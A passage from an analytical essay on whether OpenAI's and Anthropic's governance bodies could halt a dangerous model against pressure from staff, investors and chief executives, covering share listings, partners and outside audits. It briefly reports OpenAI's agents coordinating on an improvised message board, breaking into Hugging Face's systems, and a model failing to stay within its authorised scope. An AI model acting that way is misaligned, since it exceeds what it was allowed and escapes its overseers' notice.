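OpenAI's committee meets part of this test. It has a named chair, Kolter, who testified that there had been two formal requests for delay. But he did not give their dates, and outsiders don't know whether anyone would have obeyed an order that Altman opposed. Anthropic's trust has a clear power to elect directors, but its trustees would have to act through the board to stop a model.

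*Who Can Say No?* is a proposal, so it offers no evidence that companies that do better on its test have fewer accidents. The test is still useful here, because OpenAI's directors in 2023 would have done well on much of it. Everyone knew who they were and what they could decide, and they used their power. But they could not make their decision last once the people it affected had responded.

### The pressures of 2023

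Both designs deal better with a board that is short of information than with a staff that is ready to leave.

| Pressure in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving together | Weak protection against a revolt over a dismissal; better if the board only delays a model | Weak protection; staff may also be able to help the founders overrule the trust |
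| Staff wealth tied to a sale | Still a pressure, with a stock market listing reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner | Strongest while staff cannot sell most of their shares; weaker afterwards |
| A partner able to hire everyone | Microsoft still has a licence, but hiring everyone would cost far more | Large technology companies could hire many staff, but might lack rights to Anthropic's models |
| A well-connected chief executive | Altman sits on both boards | Amodei is a director, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
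| A board short of information | Strong rights to information, but no known full-time staff to use them | An executive in charge of risk could help; trustees are further from daily work |

Employees might not always side with the chief executive. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If many colleagues share these fears, employees might threaten to leave unless a board that had stopped a dangerous model kept to its decision. Two researchers are too few to show how most staff would react.

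Anthropic's listing changes the financial pressure. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and co-founders and large holders must wait up to a year.

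An employee with shares worth $5 million might sell $500,000 of them on the first day. If the board then dismissed Amodei and the price fell by a third, the remaining shares would lose $1.5 million in value before the employee could sell them. OpenAI's staff were in much the same position in 2023. Once the restrictions on selling end, the employee can sell on any trading day without the company arranging a buyer. Employees could then protect themselves from a crisis without having to reverse the board's decision.

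Being able to sell shares also makes it easier to leave, because an employee who has already sold most of them has less to lose by resigning. A listing may therefore weaken the motive for a revolt but make the threat to quit more believable.

Hiring an entire company has become much more expensive. In 2023 Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's 770 people at about $25 billion. OpenAI now has thousands of employees. If they owned a tenth of a company worth $852 billion, replacing their equity would cost $85 billion. But a partner could afford to hire the few hundred people who know how to train the best models, and that could do almost as much damage.

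Some of Anthropic's partners have the money and data centres to offer jobs to its staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, and Google has its own AI laboratory. It is less clear whether any partner has rights to Anthropic's models as broad as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's. Without such rights, people who left would have to rebuild much of their work.

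The chief executives' personal positions are harder for a board to overcome. Amodei's sister chairs Anthropic's board, and both siblings belong to the group of founders who hold most of the general vote. Altman has no block of votes, but he has spent three years working with directors who arrived after his dismissal. A board that challenged either man would again be confronting someone whom employees, investors and some of its own members knew far better than they knew the directors' reasons, though this does not show that the directors would fail to act.

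### What happened in 2026

OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was also concerned about the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

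Public accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company, without establishing whether Altman, other executives or the Safety and Security Committee made them, or whether anyone objected. Neither of OpenAI's boards is publicly known to have overruled management in 2026. The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes delay its products at considerable cost, but not what would happen if the directors wanted to stop and Altman did not.

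The Hugging Face attack is a better test of whether the directors would know when to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack followed in July, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

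Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Its power to stop a release could not have helped if it hadn't heard about them, and if it had, it either failed to see the danger or decided not to act. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. In 2023 the directors feared that their chief executive was keeping information from them. In this case management itself did not understand what was happening, so even a completely honest executive would not have known to pass on the warnings.

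The trust's directors are also not publicly known to have ever overruled Amodei. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz got the impression from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

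Anthropic's finances would allow a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments to suppliers fall due within twelve months. The listing and a private share sale should raise its funds to about $237 billion before any further spending. But its total commitments are about $895 billion, almost four times that amount, nearly all for computing. Directors who wanted to stop selling new models for years would have to explain how the company could pay. The trust's directors would matter most if the chief executive changed his mind about the promise he has made.

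### Outside support in a conflict

An outside check could give a board information that does not come from the chief executive, and it could make the board's decision harder to reverse. Most current proposals do more to provide information.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might have told OpenAI's directors in 2023 which models had skipped a safety review, but only if they were free to speak to the board directly. If they reported only to executives, the directors would still have relied on the people they were trying to supervise. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

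A legally required audit, such as the one in Illinois's law, would be more dependable than a voluntary one because a chief executive could not cancel it during a dispute. An auditor's finding could also have given the board written evidence to show the employees who were asking for it. But an audit checks whether a company follows its safety procedures, so it would not settle who should run the company. An annual report may also be no use to directors who have only days to decide.

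The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A committee with its own auditor could help directors who doubt what they are told. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it would help them least if a chief executive stopped cooperating.

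The attorneys general have more power, at least over OpenAI. They meet regularly with its leaders, and California can take a dispute over its agreement with the company to a court in San Francisco. If executives released a model that the Safety and Security Committee had ordered them to hold back, the state could try to enforce the committee's decision. The 2023 board had no comparable agreement to rely on.

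The protection is weaker if the directors give in. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the corporation, a change to its mission, a reduction of the Foundation's special rights or a move out of the state. That list does not expressly include replacing the Foundation's own directors. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a wholesale replacement, but the published summary does not specify how many days. Directors under the same pressure as in 2023 could perhaps still resign and elect successors acceptable to their chief executive within a week. The new directors would then hold every power that the attorneys general had worked to preserve.
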